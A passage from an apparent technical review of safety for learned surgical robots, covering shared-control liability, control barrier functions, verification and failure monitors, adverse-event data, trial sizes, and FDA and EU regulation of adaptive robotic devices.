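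Engineers should record and review every override, but not count each one as a mistake by the robot. People in the spring-force group disliked the force even though it made them faster, so surgeons will sometimes override help that works.

### Who is responsible

Battaglia and colleagues ask who would be legally responsible if an autonomous surgical robot harmed a patient: the surgeon, the hospital, the robot or the engineer who designed it. They see this as one reason to keep a surgeon in control and build robots that collaborate better. But shared control makes the question harder to answer, because a single movement may come from both the surgeon and the robot.

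It would help to log the surgeon's command, the robot's command, the skill score and the robot's share at every moment. In the bleeding example, the log would show that the surgeon held still and that the robot caused all of the 6 mm slide. But a log is limited by what the equipment can measure. The device Zhang and colleagues used could not measure the force of a person's hand, so they estimated it from how far the simulated instrument lagged behind the controller.

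Surgeons shouldn't be responsible for everything the robot does just because they can override it. If an instrument leaves a vessel within a second or two, a surgeon looking elsewhere has little chance to react. It would be fairer to hold surgeons responsible for what they command and for problems they have time to notice and stop. The hospital would be responsible for deciding who uses the system and how much control the robot may take. The manufacturer, in addition to its legal duties, would be responsible for how the system scores users' skill and acts on the scores.

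Hospitals also need to decide who may see the scores. If managers use them to judge surgeons, a surgeon who knows that pauses lower the score has a reason not to pause.

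## Limits on motion that no score can override

A surgeon who shares control with a robot can intervene by pushing back or pressing a pedal. A robot that moves by itself needs another safeguard, and one common design puts a separate layer of software between the planner and the motors. The planner, which may have learned from a skill score, proposes the next movement, and the layer allows, changes or blocks it. The layer's rules don't use the score, so no score can override them.

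Such a layer can stop some errors in the score from causing harm, such as when the score favors a path that cuts through a vessel whose position the software has right. Other errors can still cause harm, because the layer enforces only limits that someone has defined and relies on measurements that may be wrong.

### Walls, speed limits and force limits

A virtual fixture is a guide rail or wall that exists only in software. A guide rail applies forces that push the surgeon's hand towards a planned path. A wall, called a forbidden region, is a volume that engineers mark around a nerve or vessel, and the robot will not move the instrument into it.

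Orthopaedic robots already use virtual walls in operations on patients. The Mako, for example, keeps the surgeon's saw within the bone that the plan marks for removal. Bone suits this method because it is rigid and surgeons can fix trackers to it, so the wall moves with the leg. Soft tissue changes shape, so a tracker on one part gives little information about the position of the rest.

A speed limit is cruder, but it needs only the robot's own joint sensors, so it still works when the camera image is misleading. A force limit needs a force sensor, and how closely the robot can keep to it depends on speed. If tissue pushes back with an extra 0.5 newtons for every millimetre the instrument presses in, and the robot takes a tenth of a second to react, an instrument moving at 12 mm per second travels another 1.2 mm after reaching the limit and exceeds it by 0.6 newtons. At 50 mm per second,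 it exceeds the limit by 2.5 newtons.

### Slowing down before the wall

A fast instrument can also overshoot a wall. A control barrier function deals with this by lowering the permitted speed as the instrument gets closer. Let *d* be the distance to the vessel and *m* the safety margin, so that

$$h = d - m$$

is the distance the instrument may still travel. The layer only allows movements that satisfy

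$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

where γ is a rate constant that the engineers choose. If the vessel stays still, *h* shrinks at the speed *v* at which the instrument approaches, so the condition becomes $v \le \gamma h$.

Suppose the instrument is 8 mm from a vessel and the margin is 2 mm, which leaves 6 mm. If γ is 2 per second, the instrument may approach at no more than 12 mm per second, even if the planner commands a higher speed. At 5 mm from the vessel the limit is 6 mm per second, and at 2 mm it is zero. An instrument that always moves at the limit is $6e^{-2t}$ mm from the margin after *t* seconds, so it gets closer to the margin but never crosses it.

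The layer should change the planner's movement as little as possible. Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, use a formula that amounts to

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v + \max(-n\cdot v - \gamma h,\; 0)\,n$$

where *v* is now the planned velocity and *n* is an arrow of length 1 pointing away from the danger. If the planner asks for 20 mm per second towards the vessel and 5 mm per second sideways, the formula adds 8 mm per second away from the vessel. The instrument then approaches at 12 mm per second and still moves sideways at 5.

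If the target is directly behind the vessel, there is no sideways movement to keep, and the robot can get stuck at the margin. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows this problem in simulation, where many paths ended at unwanted resting points on the edges of obstacles. Training the controller and the filter together got the robot to its goal from the same starting points.

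These limits depend on *d* being correct. If the camera overstates the distance by 3 mm, it reports 8 mm when the vessel is 5 mm away, and the layer allows 12 mm per second instead of the correct 6. An instrument moving at the permitted speed would touch the vessel after 0.9 seconds, still travelling at 2 mm per second, while the software calculated that it was 1 mm short of its stopping point.

Engineers can subtract the largest error they expect. Subtracting 3 mm makes *h* 3 mm and the cap 6 mm per second, which is safe even in the worst case. The drawback is that the robot can't get within 5 mm of the vessel when the camera is accurate. Larger errors make the method useless. Chen and colleagues' estimates of the needle driver's position from surgical video were off by 6.3 mm on average, and subtracting that much would leave nothing of the 6 mm.

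### Verifying a policy for tissue retraction

In an early surgical experiment, Pore, Corsi and colleagues tried to build safety limits into a policy and then check the result mathematically (*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, 2021). They trained a simulated da Vinci arm to lift the fat covering a kidney and expose a tumour, and reduced its reward whenever it left a safe workspace or touched an organ. They also trained a second policy without this penalty.

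They then checked both policies against eleven limits, such as not leaving the workspace on the side of the spine. The software worked with whole ranges of inputs, because running the robot many times would only sample its behaviour. The network gives each possible movement a number, and the robot makes the movement with the highest one. Suppose that for a range of positions, the number for moving towards the spine always lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the number for staying still lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The robot will never move towards the spine from those positions. If the two ranges overlap, the software splits the positions into smaller groups and checks each one.

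The resulting violation rate, the share of possible inputs for which the policy would break the limit, averaged 3.07% with the penalty and 27.02% without it. The robot exposed the tumour about equally well in both cases.

The violation rate was well above average in the most dangerous direction, on the side of the spine, where it was 24.4% even with the penalty and 91.4% without it. Another limit had a rate of 9.4%, and the remaining nine had no violations. The method produced a map of where the policy is unsafe, although Pore and colleagues describe it as guaranteeing safety with high confidence. The map is still useful because engineers can see the dangerous states before the robot enters them.

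The violation rate is also not the probability of an accident, because a robot visits some states more often than others. In 1,000 simulated attempts, the safer policy rarely entered the states that cause violations.

Training on some of the limits could make the robot worse at obeying others. One policy trained with only three of them broke a fourth for 100% of the possible inputs, compared with 29.8% for the policy trained with no limits. A robot trained to avoid some hazards may move towards one that was left out of its training.

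### A filter over learned policies

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, put a separate barrier layer on top of finished policies. The layer needs to predict how the robot will respond to a command, so they trained a network on demonstrations to make this prediction, measured its largest errors, and designed the barrier to allow for them. A second barrier keeps the robot near states that appear in the demonstrations, because the network's predictions are unreliable elsewhere.

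They tested the layer with three controllers on four simulated tasks, including picking up a needle and retrieving gauze. Each task had a forbidden sphere or cylinder in the way, which makes eight combinations, with 60 attempts at each. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the eight:

| Controller | Collisions without the layer | Collisions with it | Success without collision, with the layer |
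|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning guided by demonstrations | 50–98% | 0% | 55–100% |
| Imitation learning | 58–100% | 0–18% | 12–97% |
| Following a fixed path | 47–100% | 0–17% | 20–100% |

The layer prevented most collisions, and with the first controller it prevented all of them. The paper includes a proof that a robot that starts safe stays safe if the network's errors stay within the measured bounds. Some versions still collided in up to 18% of attempts, so at least one of the proof's assumptions must have failed for those versions.

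The robot could avoid collisions and still fail at its task. The imitation policy picked up the needle in 99% of attempts when nothing was in the way. With a forbidden cylinder and the layer switched on, it collided in 5% of attempts and succeeded in 12%. In the other 83% it neither collided nor succeeded, probably because the layer pushed it into positions from which it had never learned to continue.

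The team also ran ten trials on a real da Vinci research robot. The policy trained by reinforcement learning entered the forbidden region every time without the layer and never with it. Ten trials without a violation are still consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 31%.

The forbidden regions were simple, stationary shapes that the researchers placed by hand. The layer checked only the position of the instrument's tip, so the shaft could have passed through a region undetected. Hu and colleagues plan to have software find the forbidden regions from camera images, which would make the barrier depend on perception, as in the 3 mm example.

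Empleo and colleagues used a barrier to keep the needle tip inside, rather than outside, an egg-shaped region between the entry and exit points so that the robot could not rip the stitch out. They tested it only on a recorded path, because their simulator could not run it live.

### How a flawed score uses up the margin

A barrier partly fixes the problem in the earlier example, where the score favoured a path 1 mm from a vessel. A 2 mm margin rules out that path. But a path 2 mm from the vessel is almost as short and still scores about 92, compared with 87 for the detour that surgeons take at 10 mm. The robot will therefore always pass at 2 mm.

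Engineers might set an emergency minimum of 2 mm between the robot and a blood vessel, expecting the robot to seldom get that close. A planner that maximises a flawed score makes that minimum the usual distance. If the camera overstates the distance by 3 mm, a path planned at 10 mm still clears the vessel by 7 mm, but a path planned at 2 mm goes 1 mm into it. A better score therefore still matters when there is a barrier, because it keeps the robot away from situations where the barrier has to be exactly right.

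A 10 mm margin would solve this for an instrument that is just passing by, but it would also make much of surgery impossible, since a robot has to touch an artery to clip it. A person or software has to turn off the margin for that step and restore it afterwards, so the margin gives no protection while the clip closes.

Tissue also moves. If breathing carries the vessel towards the instrument at 5 mm per second, the safe approach speed in the first example drops from 12 to 7 mm per second. Once less than 2.5 mm remains, the instrument has to back away, which a region fixed in space would not make it do. The instrument also moves tissue. Pulling the fat aside may drag a vessel into a space that was empty when someone drew the boundary. The review *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics* (2023) similarly criticizes policies like the one Pore and colleagues trained, which rely on being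 given the tissue's position and perform badly when the patient moves.

Some hazards cannot be defined by a boundary in space. Tearing, for instance, depends on how the robot pulls as well as where. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) discusses filters that learn from camera images to detect hazards that are hard to express as a formula, such as spilling the contents of a bag. One such filter prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag.

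### Detecting failures that nobody specified

A monitor can look for signs of error without a list of forbidden places. Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020), in *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, built one that takes only instrument motion as input. They reviewed the JIGSAWS suturing videos and marked 144 of 793 gestures as erroneous, for example because the person dropped the needle or needed several attempts to position it. One network recognises the current gesture, and a second, trained for that gesture, classifies the movement as erroneous or not.

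When given the correct gesture, the best version of the software caught 76% of erroneous moments and wrongly flagged 27% of safe ones. Its AUC was 0.93 for two gestures in which the usual error was letting the instrument go out of view, but only 0.50, or chance level, for positioning the needle. The full system, which also had to recognise the gesture, had an average AUC of 0.81. As in some other tests on JIGSAWS, the networks had been trained on other attempts by the same people.

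On average, the alarm came after the error, by 57 milliseconds in suturing and 1,693 milliseconds in moving blocks with a simulated robot. The abstract calls these delays "average reaction time" windows, which makes them sound like warning times. The timing varied widely. In suturing, 44% of alarms came before the error, but when the person was pushing the needle through, the alarm was 2.6 seconds late on average. A simpler version that ignored gestures gave 221 milliseconds of warning in suturing, but its AUC was only 0.71.

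Later monitors add video. *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh, 2026) describes one that combines video with motion data and written descriptions of the activity. It improved on earlier methods by up to 5% on JIGSAWS and 16.6% on another dataset, measured by a score that counts both missed errors and false alarms.

The strongest recent results come from a monitor for autonomous robots that needs no examples of failure. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a network on successful demonstrations to predict how the camera image should change after a command. The monitor raises an alarm if the real image is too unlike any the network would predict. They set the threshold at the largest mismatch in 19 successful runs.

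The tests covered four tasks, two in simulation and two on a real robot with artificial tissue. Using a camera near the instrument's tip, the monitor detected 95.6% of 320 failures and gave false alarms in 2.5% of 80 successful runs. It detected a smaller share of the failures that arose naturally (87.8%) than of those the researchers caused on purpose (98.7%). With a fixed camera, it detected only 46.2% of failures.

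The average delay was 0.98 seconds. At 12 mm per second an instrument travels nearly 12 mm in that time, so an alarm about an instrument 8 mm from a vessel could easily come too late. For failures where objects started in unfamiliar places, the delay averaged 3.4 seconds. Empleo and colleagues had a similar problem with a monitor that compares the predictions of several policies. The robot dropped the needle at step 8, but the monitor did not detect this until step 30. Monitors like these can stop a robot from continuing with an empty gripper, but a barrier or speed limit is needed to guard against fast movements towards a vessel.

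### When stopping does harm

Most of these systems respond to danger by stopping the robot, on the assumption that a still instrument is safe, but stopping can also cause injury. If the robot stops with a needle halfway through tissue that moves 5 mm with each breath, the tissue slides along the needle or tears. Opening the gripper would avoid that, but it would be the wrong response if the gripper was holding a bleeding vessel shut.

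The right response therefore depends on the step. The robot might need to hold still, reduce the tension, follow the tissue's movement or withdraw the instrument along the path it came in by. Engineers have to work out the response for each step beforehand, and the robot has to identify the current step correctly. Even if the robot hands control to the surgeon, it needs a response for the time the handover takes.

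False alarms add to the risk. In a 17-step procedure like SRT-H's, a monitor with a 2.5% false-alarm rate at each step would interrupt 35% of flawless operations. Huang and colleagues trained their monitor four times and got an average false-alarm rate of 4.7%, which would raise that share to 56%. Raising the threshold would reduce these interruptions but miss more failures. The threshold also keeps its false-alarm rate only if future operations resemble the 19 successful runs, and an operation on a new patient may not.

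### Which failures hospitals report

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about surgical robots between 2000 and 2013, a period with about 1.75 million robotic operations. The reports include 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, still calls this the most comprehensive data available. These were the most common malfunctions:

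| Problem | Share of reports | Could a limit on motion help? |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces falling into the patient | 14.7% | Rarely |
| Electrical arcing from an instrument | 10.5% | No |
| Unintended operation of an instrument | 8.6% | Sometimes |
| System errors | 5.0% | Sometimes |
| Video or imaging problems | 2.6% | No, and they may disable the limit |

The last column is a judgement based on how the limits work. A force limit might prevent some breakages. A barrier could stop an unintended movement caused by a fault in the planner, but not one caused by a fault in the motors, which receive their commands after the barrier has checked them. A video fault is a particular problem because it can remove the planner's view of a vessel and the barrier's measurement of the distance to it at once, which is a good reason to give the two separate sensors where possible.

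In 10.4% of the reported events, the team had to interrupt the operation, most often to switch to a technique without the robot. *When seconds matter*, a review of emergency robotic surgery, recommends planning in advance how to troubleshoot a fault, find broken fragments and switch techniques in time. A team using an autonomous robot would need the same preparation, including a surgeon in the room who can finish the operation without the robot.

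These figures can't show how often robots fail, because hospitals and manufacturers don't report everything. Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their numbers as lower bounds. Studies that follow every operation find higher rates. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* covers 295 operations with a different robot, the Senhance. Of these, 3.4% had a malfunction, 7.8% had collisions and 25.4% had problems with limited motion. *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026* gives malfunction rates of 0.4% to 4.6%.

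Hardware failures also account for most reported problems with hip replacement robots. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 546 problems reported between 2017 and 2021, of which 55.7% were hardware failures during surgery.

In nearly all of these operations a surgeon chose the movements, so the reports contain little about the errors an autonomous planner would make. But a planner would also make some of the surgeons' errors. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* quotes a report in which the surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, and the patient died. If software misidentified the anatomy in the same way, it would draw the forbidden region around the wrong structure, and the robot could cut the artery without breaking any limits.

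## What would have to be shown before use on patients

Limits on motion reduce the harm a flawed score can do, but a hospital would still need evidence that the score measures skill and that the robot operates well. Most assessment models are too early in development to provide that evidence. Barati and colleagues rated the 92 studies in their October 2026 review on NASA's technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic research) to 9 (proven in routine use). They put 71 (77.2%) at level 3, which here means a proof of concept tested on limited or benchmark data such as JIGSAWS. Another 19 were at level 4 (tested in a laboratory or simulator), and only two were higher.

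Levels 3 and 4 are both far from use on patients, and they are hard to tell apart. The two reviewers initially agreed on the level of only 67.4% of the studies. Most of their disagreements were about whether a laboratory test with human participants was enough for level 4.

Of the 92 studies, 35 (38%) had no external validation. The other 57 had some, but 24 of them only tested the model on another task in the same dataset. For example, a model in this group could have learned from suturing in JIGSAWS and then graded knot-tying by the same eight people. Nineteen studies used a different dataset, and only 14 used data from another institution.

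The review assigns level 0 to the 89 studies (96.7%) that only classified performance. Most of these studies tested software without connecting it to a robot, so the figure shows that very few researchers have tried to link skill assessment to a robot's actions, not that attempts have failed.

### Testing on surgeons the model has never seen

Researchers test models on JIGSAWS in two standard ways. The easier test uses new attempts by surgeons who are in the training data, and the stricter one uses a surgeon who is not. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021), a review, calls the stricter test the gold standard because a model can't pass it by learning the habits of particular surgeons.

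A model can be much less accurate on surgeons it wasn't trained on. In *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment*, Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 versions of a model that classifies people as novices, intermediates or experts. In all three exercises, every version correctly classified all new attempts by surgeons it had been trained on. On surgeons who were new to them, the versions' accuracy ranged from 75% to about 97%.

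Rezaei and colleagues explain the perfect scores by pointing out that all of a surgeon's attempts have the same experience label. A model that identifies the surgeon, perhaps from their tempo or the way they handle the instruments, can therefore repeat the label from training.

On unfamiliar surgeons, the weaker versions scored exactly 75% or 87.5%, which is six or seven out of eight. A model would get these scores if it classified every attempt by six or seven surgeons correctly and every attempt by the others wrongly. If so, the test effectively has eight results, however many recordings it includes.

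The easier test can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. In *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery*, Hu, Ranne and colleagues (2026) trained seven models to predict the JIGSAWS suturing ratings. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings. A CNN is a network designed for images, and an LSTM is a network that processes a recording in order and retains information from earlier parts.

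| Model | Input | New attempts by known surgeons | New surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Video | 0.898 | 0.568 |
| CNN with LSTM | Video | 0.861 | 0.843 |
| Transformer | Video | 0.821 | 0.635 |
| LSTM | Motion | 0.642 | 0.612 |
| Transformer | Motion | 0.560 | −0.013 |
| Paired LSTMs | Video and motion | 0.857 | 0.671 |
| Paired transformers | Video and motion | 0.808 | 0.654 |

The plain CNN came first in the easier test but sixth in the stricter one. The motion-only transformer's output had no useful relationship with the ratings of new surgeons.

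Hu and colleagues also noticed that while people pulled the needle through, the motion-based score often jumped as the video-based score dropped. They suggest that the pull was smooth, which looks skilful in motion data, while the video showed the tissue stretching. A robot trained to maximise the motion-based score could learn to pull smoothly but much too hard.

The gap between the two tests appeared as early as 2016, when Fard and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 16% after they switched to unfamiliar surgeons. It also appears outside JIGSAWS. The Hinotori model, which used data from real operations, did much worse on new surgeons too.

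*Video-based surgical skill assessment using 3D convolutional neural networks* (2019) argues that JIGSAWS is too small for the stricter test to give meaningful results. The dataset has only two experts, so a model tested on one of them has learned what an expert looks like only from the other. A poor result may then reflect the lack of examples more than a fault in the method. This is a good reason to record more surgeons, but it doesn't justify going back to the easier test, which a model can pass without measuring skill.

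Even with a large clinical dataset, researchers have to test a model on surgeons who are not in the training data to show that it works for new surgeons. Rezaei and colleagues reached 89.2% accuracy on videos of cataract surgery, but they divided the data by video, so the same surgeon could appear in both training and testing. They don't claim that this result applies to new surgeons.

### The evidence in order

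Before developers use a skill score to help decide how a robot moves in a patient, they need several kinds of evidence. It makes sense to collect the cheapest and safest evidence first, because a failure at that stage can prevent a pointless animal experiment or a dangerous trial.

The score first has to agree with expert raters, and there should be several of them because experts often disagree. A single surgeon rated all the JIGSAWS recordings, so a model that correlates at 0.84 with those ratings may partly have learned that surgeon's preferences. A fairer test is whether the model agrees with a panel of experts about as well as another expert would.

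A learned motion model also has to improve predictions of patient outcomes beyond what the hospital's existing information allows. The existing evidence is weakest on this point. In the gallbladder data that STITCHES reported, motion data added little to predictions based on clinical details. A convincing study would include many surgeons, adjust for the difficulty of each case, and count each operation once.

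Developers must also show that the score works at hospitals that supplied no training data. A new hospital may have different cameras, patients and versions of the robot, and its raters may have different standards. Developers should therefore freeze the model before the test and report each hospital's results separately. An average accuracy of 85% across four hospitals could mean 95% at three of them and 55% at the fourth.

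The score then has to stay valid on motion that a robot produces. Barati and colleagues' categories of external validation cover new tasks, datasets and institutions, but not robot-produced motion. To test this, a robot could make 200 stitches on animal tissue, using policies that range from poor to good and including some trained to maximise the score. Reviewers who don't know the scores would measure where the needle came out and how much the tissue tore.

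The highest-scoring stitches matter most in this test, because training pushes the robot towards them. If the top 20 tear the tissue more often than the middle 20, the score is a bad training target, even if it tracks quality well across all 200.

After that, the robot itself has to do well on outcomes measured separately from the score, such as leaks and torn tissue. Shahid and colleagues say no single metric is enough and recommend a scorecard covering technical performance, motion, safety and clinical validity. The test environment also matters. Nagy and Haidegger rank environments from 1, a training phantom, to 5, a realistic setting that changes during the operation, such as a living body with its natural movement. Organs removed from an animal, like those in the SRT-H experiment, are at level 4. They don't bleed or move with breathing, so a robot that succeeds on them still needs testing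 in live animals before it operates on people.

### How many runs without a failure

SRT-H succeeded in eight runs out of eight, which is less evidence than it might seem. If a robot's true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is $p^8$. The lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* that makes this chance 2.5%:

$$p^8 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/8} \approx 0.63$$

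A robot that fails more than a third of the time could therefore have produced the same result by chance. The same calculation applies to a skill model that classifies all eight JIGSAWS surgeons correctly.

Showing that failures are rare takes far more runs. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the developers need enough runs that a robot with a 1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting through all of them:

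$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

That means 299 runs without a failure. This calculation and the whole table use 5% instead of 2.5% because the only concern is that the failure rate might be too high. At 2.5%, the number would be 368.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
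| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The developers have to choose the number of runs and the definition of failure before testing begins. If the robot fails on run 200 and they change its software, the count should start again, because the earlier runs tested the old software. A run in which someone had to take over should count as a failure even if the stitch turned out well.

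A robot needs a true failure rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. At 0.5%, it would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it would fail the test about one time in four. Developers who expect an occasional failure would do better to plan a longer test that allows one or two.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which is often untrue. Suppose a team does 300 runs on 30 organs, ten on each. Runs on the same organ tend to succeed or fail together, because some organs are easier than others. A standard correction divides the number of runs by

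$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of runs per organ and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 runs are worth only about 107 independent ones, and a perfect result rules out only failure rates above about 2.8%. The team would also have to estimate ρ from somewhere else, since a test with no failures says nothing about how failures cluster.

Each run should also be a whole operation rather than a single step, because patients undergo whole operations. In a 17-step procedure, 18 operations contain 306 steps, which is enough to show that fewer than 1% of steps fail if none of them fails. But a robot that fails at 1% of steps would fail in 16% of operations if it couldn't recover.

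Showing that a robot causes a rare, serious injury less often than surgeons do would take a very large number of operations. If surgeons cause the injury in three operations out of 1,000, the robot would need to complete 998 without causing it. Developers can easily run thousands of attempts in a simulator, but these can reveal only the kinds of failure that the simulator includes. No laboratory is likely to do a thousand operations on live animals, so some uncertainty about rare injuries will remain when the first patient is treated.

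### Supervised trials in patients

Because of this uncertainty, the first patients should be few, and a surgeon should supervise every operation closely. The IDEAL framework, which surgeons and researchers developed for evaluating new operations, sets out how to proceed from there. Its name stands for its five stages:

- **Idea:** a surgeon uses the new method on one patient or a handful, and reports what happened, including failures.
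- **Development:** a small group of surgeons treats perhaps a few dozen patients and keeps refining the method, recording every change.
- **Exploration:** more surgeons and hospitals take part, agree on how to do the operation and measure its results, and study how long it takes to learn.
- **Assessment:** a trial, usually randomised, compares the method with standard care.
- **Long-term study:** registries follow large numbers of patients to find rare or late problems.

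A later version of the framework, for devices, adds a first stage for laboratory and animal work. The framework suits surgery better than the usual sequence of drug trials because surgeons improve an operation as they learn it, whereas a drug stays the same.

A learned robot is awkward to fit into these stages. During Development, engineers can retrain it between patients as long as they report each version. They need to stop retraining it by Assessment, because if they retrain it halfway through a randomised trial, the trial's result will be an average over two versions, only one of which will be used afterwards.

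Supervision also makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a robot does 100 operations, the surgeon steps in six times, and no patient is hurt. For the robot and surgeon together, this rules out an injury rate above about 3%. But the surgeon could need to step in in as many as 11.5% of operations. Some of the six interventions may have been unnecessary, so an independent panel should review the recordings. Without this review, a hospital might conclude that the robot is safe when the surgeon kept the patients safe, and then relax the supervision.

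The comparative trial would have to be large. If 5% of patients have a serious complication with standard care, showing that the robot's rate is no more than 2 percentage points higher would take about 1,860 patients in each group. This assumes the usual one-sided 2.5% test and an 80% chance of success if the true rates are equal. A smaller trial could compare something measured in every patient, such as operating time, but that wouldn't settle whether the robot is safe.

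### What the FDA has cleared so far

Robots already do parts of some operations by themselves. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) found 49 surgical robots cleared in the US between 2015 and 2023. They rated each robot's autonomy on a scale that starts at level 1, for robots under the surgeon's continuous control. Forty-two were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3, with none higher.

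The three robots at level 3 plan and carry out bone milling, prostate biopsies and the removal of hair follicles for transplants. None of them stitches soft tissue. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, repeats the resulting figure of 6% but misleadingly gives suturing and tissue manipulation as examples of what such robots can do.

Reviewers don't agree on the levels either. *Surgery 4.0*, published in 2026, puts robotic bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery, because the machine removes tissue in a programmed sequence while the surgeon only supervises. Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at level 3. They also point out that the level doesn't measure risk, which depends on the procedure. A robot that harvests hair follicles by itself is less risky than one that slightly assists a surgeon next to an artery.

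Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data, including all three at level 3. Makers described machine learning in their FDA submissions for only two of the robots, which used it for tasks such as controlling the camera, measuring distances and aligning the patient with a scan. None of these tasks involves a skill score, so a company that wanted to sell a robot whose movements depend on one would have no close precedent among the 49.

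### The rules in late 2026

The FDA treats all 49 surgical robots it has cleared as moderate-risk devices. Of these, 44 took the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. The other five took the De Novo route, which is for devices with no such predecessor. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which each new robot differs only slightly from the last, but the differences add up and nobody has assessed them as a whole. Some experts expect the FDA to treat robots at levels 4 and 5 as high-risk devices, which need the agency's strictest form of approval.

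Another problem is that makers of AI software want to keep updating it. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative, in which the maker submits a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

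In a presentation on the guidance, the FDA says such a plan has three parts. The maker describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will retrain and test the software, and assesses the benefits and risks. The changes must maintain or improve safety or effectiveness and keep the device within its intended use. The maker must also consider how they affect the device's hardware and other software, and the combined effect of several changes.

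The EU regulates surgical robots under the Medical Device Regulation. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body must check the maker's evidence. The regulation puts a treatment device in the highest risk class if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how it treats the patient. A robot that assesses the state of the tissue and acts on that assessment by itself could well fall under this rule.

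The EU's AI Act will add requirements for high-risk systems, including rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. For AI in products such as medical devices, these were due to apply from August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* confirms. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

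The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component", one of the things that can make an AI system high-risk. Software no longer counts if its maker intends it solely for purposes such as automation or optimising performance. According to the European Parliament's summary, this exemption is for software whose failure poses no risk to health or safety. A motion planner that steers a needle towards an artery would not qualify, even if the robot's maker described its purpose as automation, because its failure could injure the patient.

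The overlap between the two sets of rules may shrink. The amendment lets the European Commission limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection, and CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* lists medical devices among the areas covered. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes an earlier Commission proposal, from December 2025, to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

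The international standard IEC 80601-2-77 covers the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment. Manufacturers use standards like this to show regulators that a machine is sound, but a robot could still clip the wrong duct even if it met every electrical and mechanical requirement.

IEC TR 60601-4-1 gives guidance on medical equipment with some autonomy. Nagy and Haidegger explain that it describes autonomy by who performs each of four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. This is more informative than a single autonomy level because it shows which decisions have passed from the surgeon to the machine. Lee and colleagues criticise the guidance for concentrating on technical measures and including too little on how people and robots work together.

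### If the score is retrained and the robot moves differently

Suppose a company retrains its skill score on 500 new recordings, and the score's correlation with expert ratings rises from 0.80 to 0.84. The company then uses the new score to retrain its stitching robot, which now works faster but passes 3 mm from a blood vessel instead of 8 mm. The change is an improvement by the test used for the score, but it raises the question of whether the robot is now a new device.

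In the US, the company may need a new submission when it changes its system. The FDA's presentation gives the example of a system that highlights possible cancers in medical images. Its authorised plan allows the maker to speed up the software as long as accuracy does not fall below a set level. Retraining that makes the software 20% faster with equivalent accuracy therefore needs no new submission, but the maker has to submit again to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't mention that change.

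A plan that covered only the accuracy of the skill score would not cover the robot's new path. The path is the scoring software's effect on another piece of software, and the company is supposed to assess that effect. A path 5 mm closer to a vessel could affect safety, so the company would very probably need a new submission.

A better plan would set limits on the robot's behaviour. It might allow retraining only if the retrained robot stays at least 8 mm from marked vessels, pulls no harder than before, and completes 299 operations on unused test tissue without a failure. A version that met these conditions would be allowed however much its score had changed, but the version that passes 3 mm from a vessel would not. That version would also be a new device in the ordinary sense, since the earlier tests provide little evidence about how the robot performs at that distance.

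How soon a new score changes the robot's motion depends on how the robot uses it. If the score only filters demonstrations or serves as a reward, the motion doesn't change until engineers retrain the policy, which is an obvious time to test it. If the score sets the robot's share of control during an operation, the motion changes as soon as the new score is installed. Suppose the robot's share is 0.5 × (1 − the surgeon's rating), and the new score lowers an expert's rating from 0.9 to 0.7. The robot's share then triples, from 0.05 to 0.15, although the motion-planning software is unchanged. A company could easily mistake the new score for a minor update to an assessment tool.

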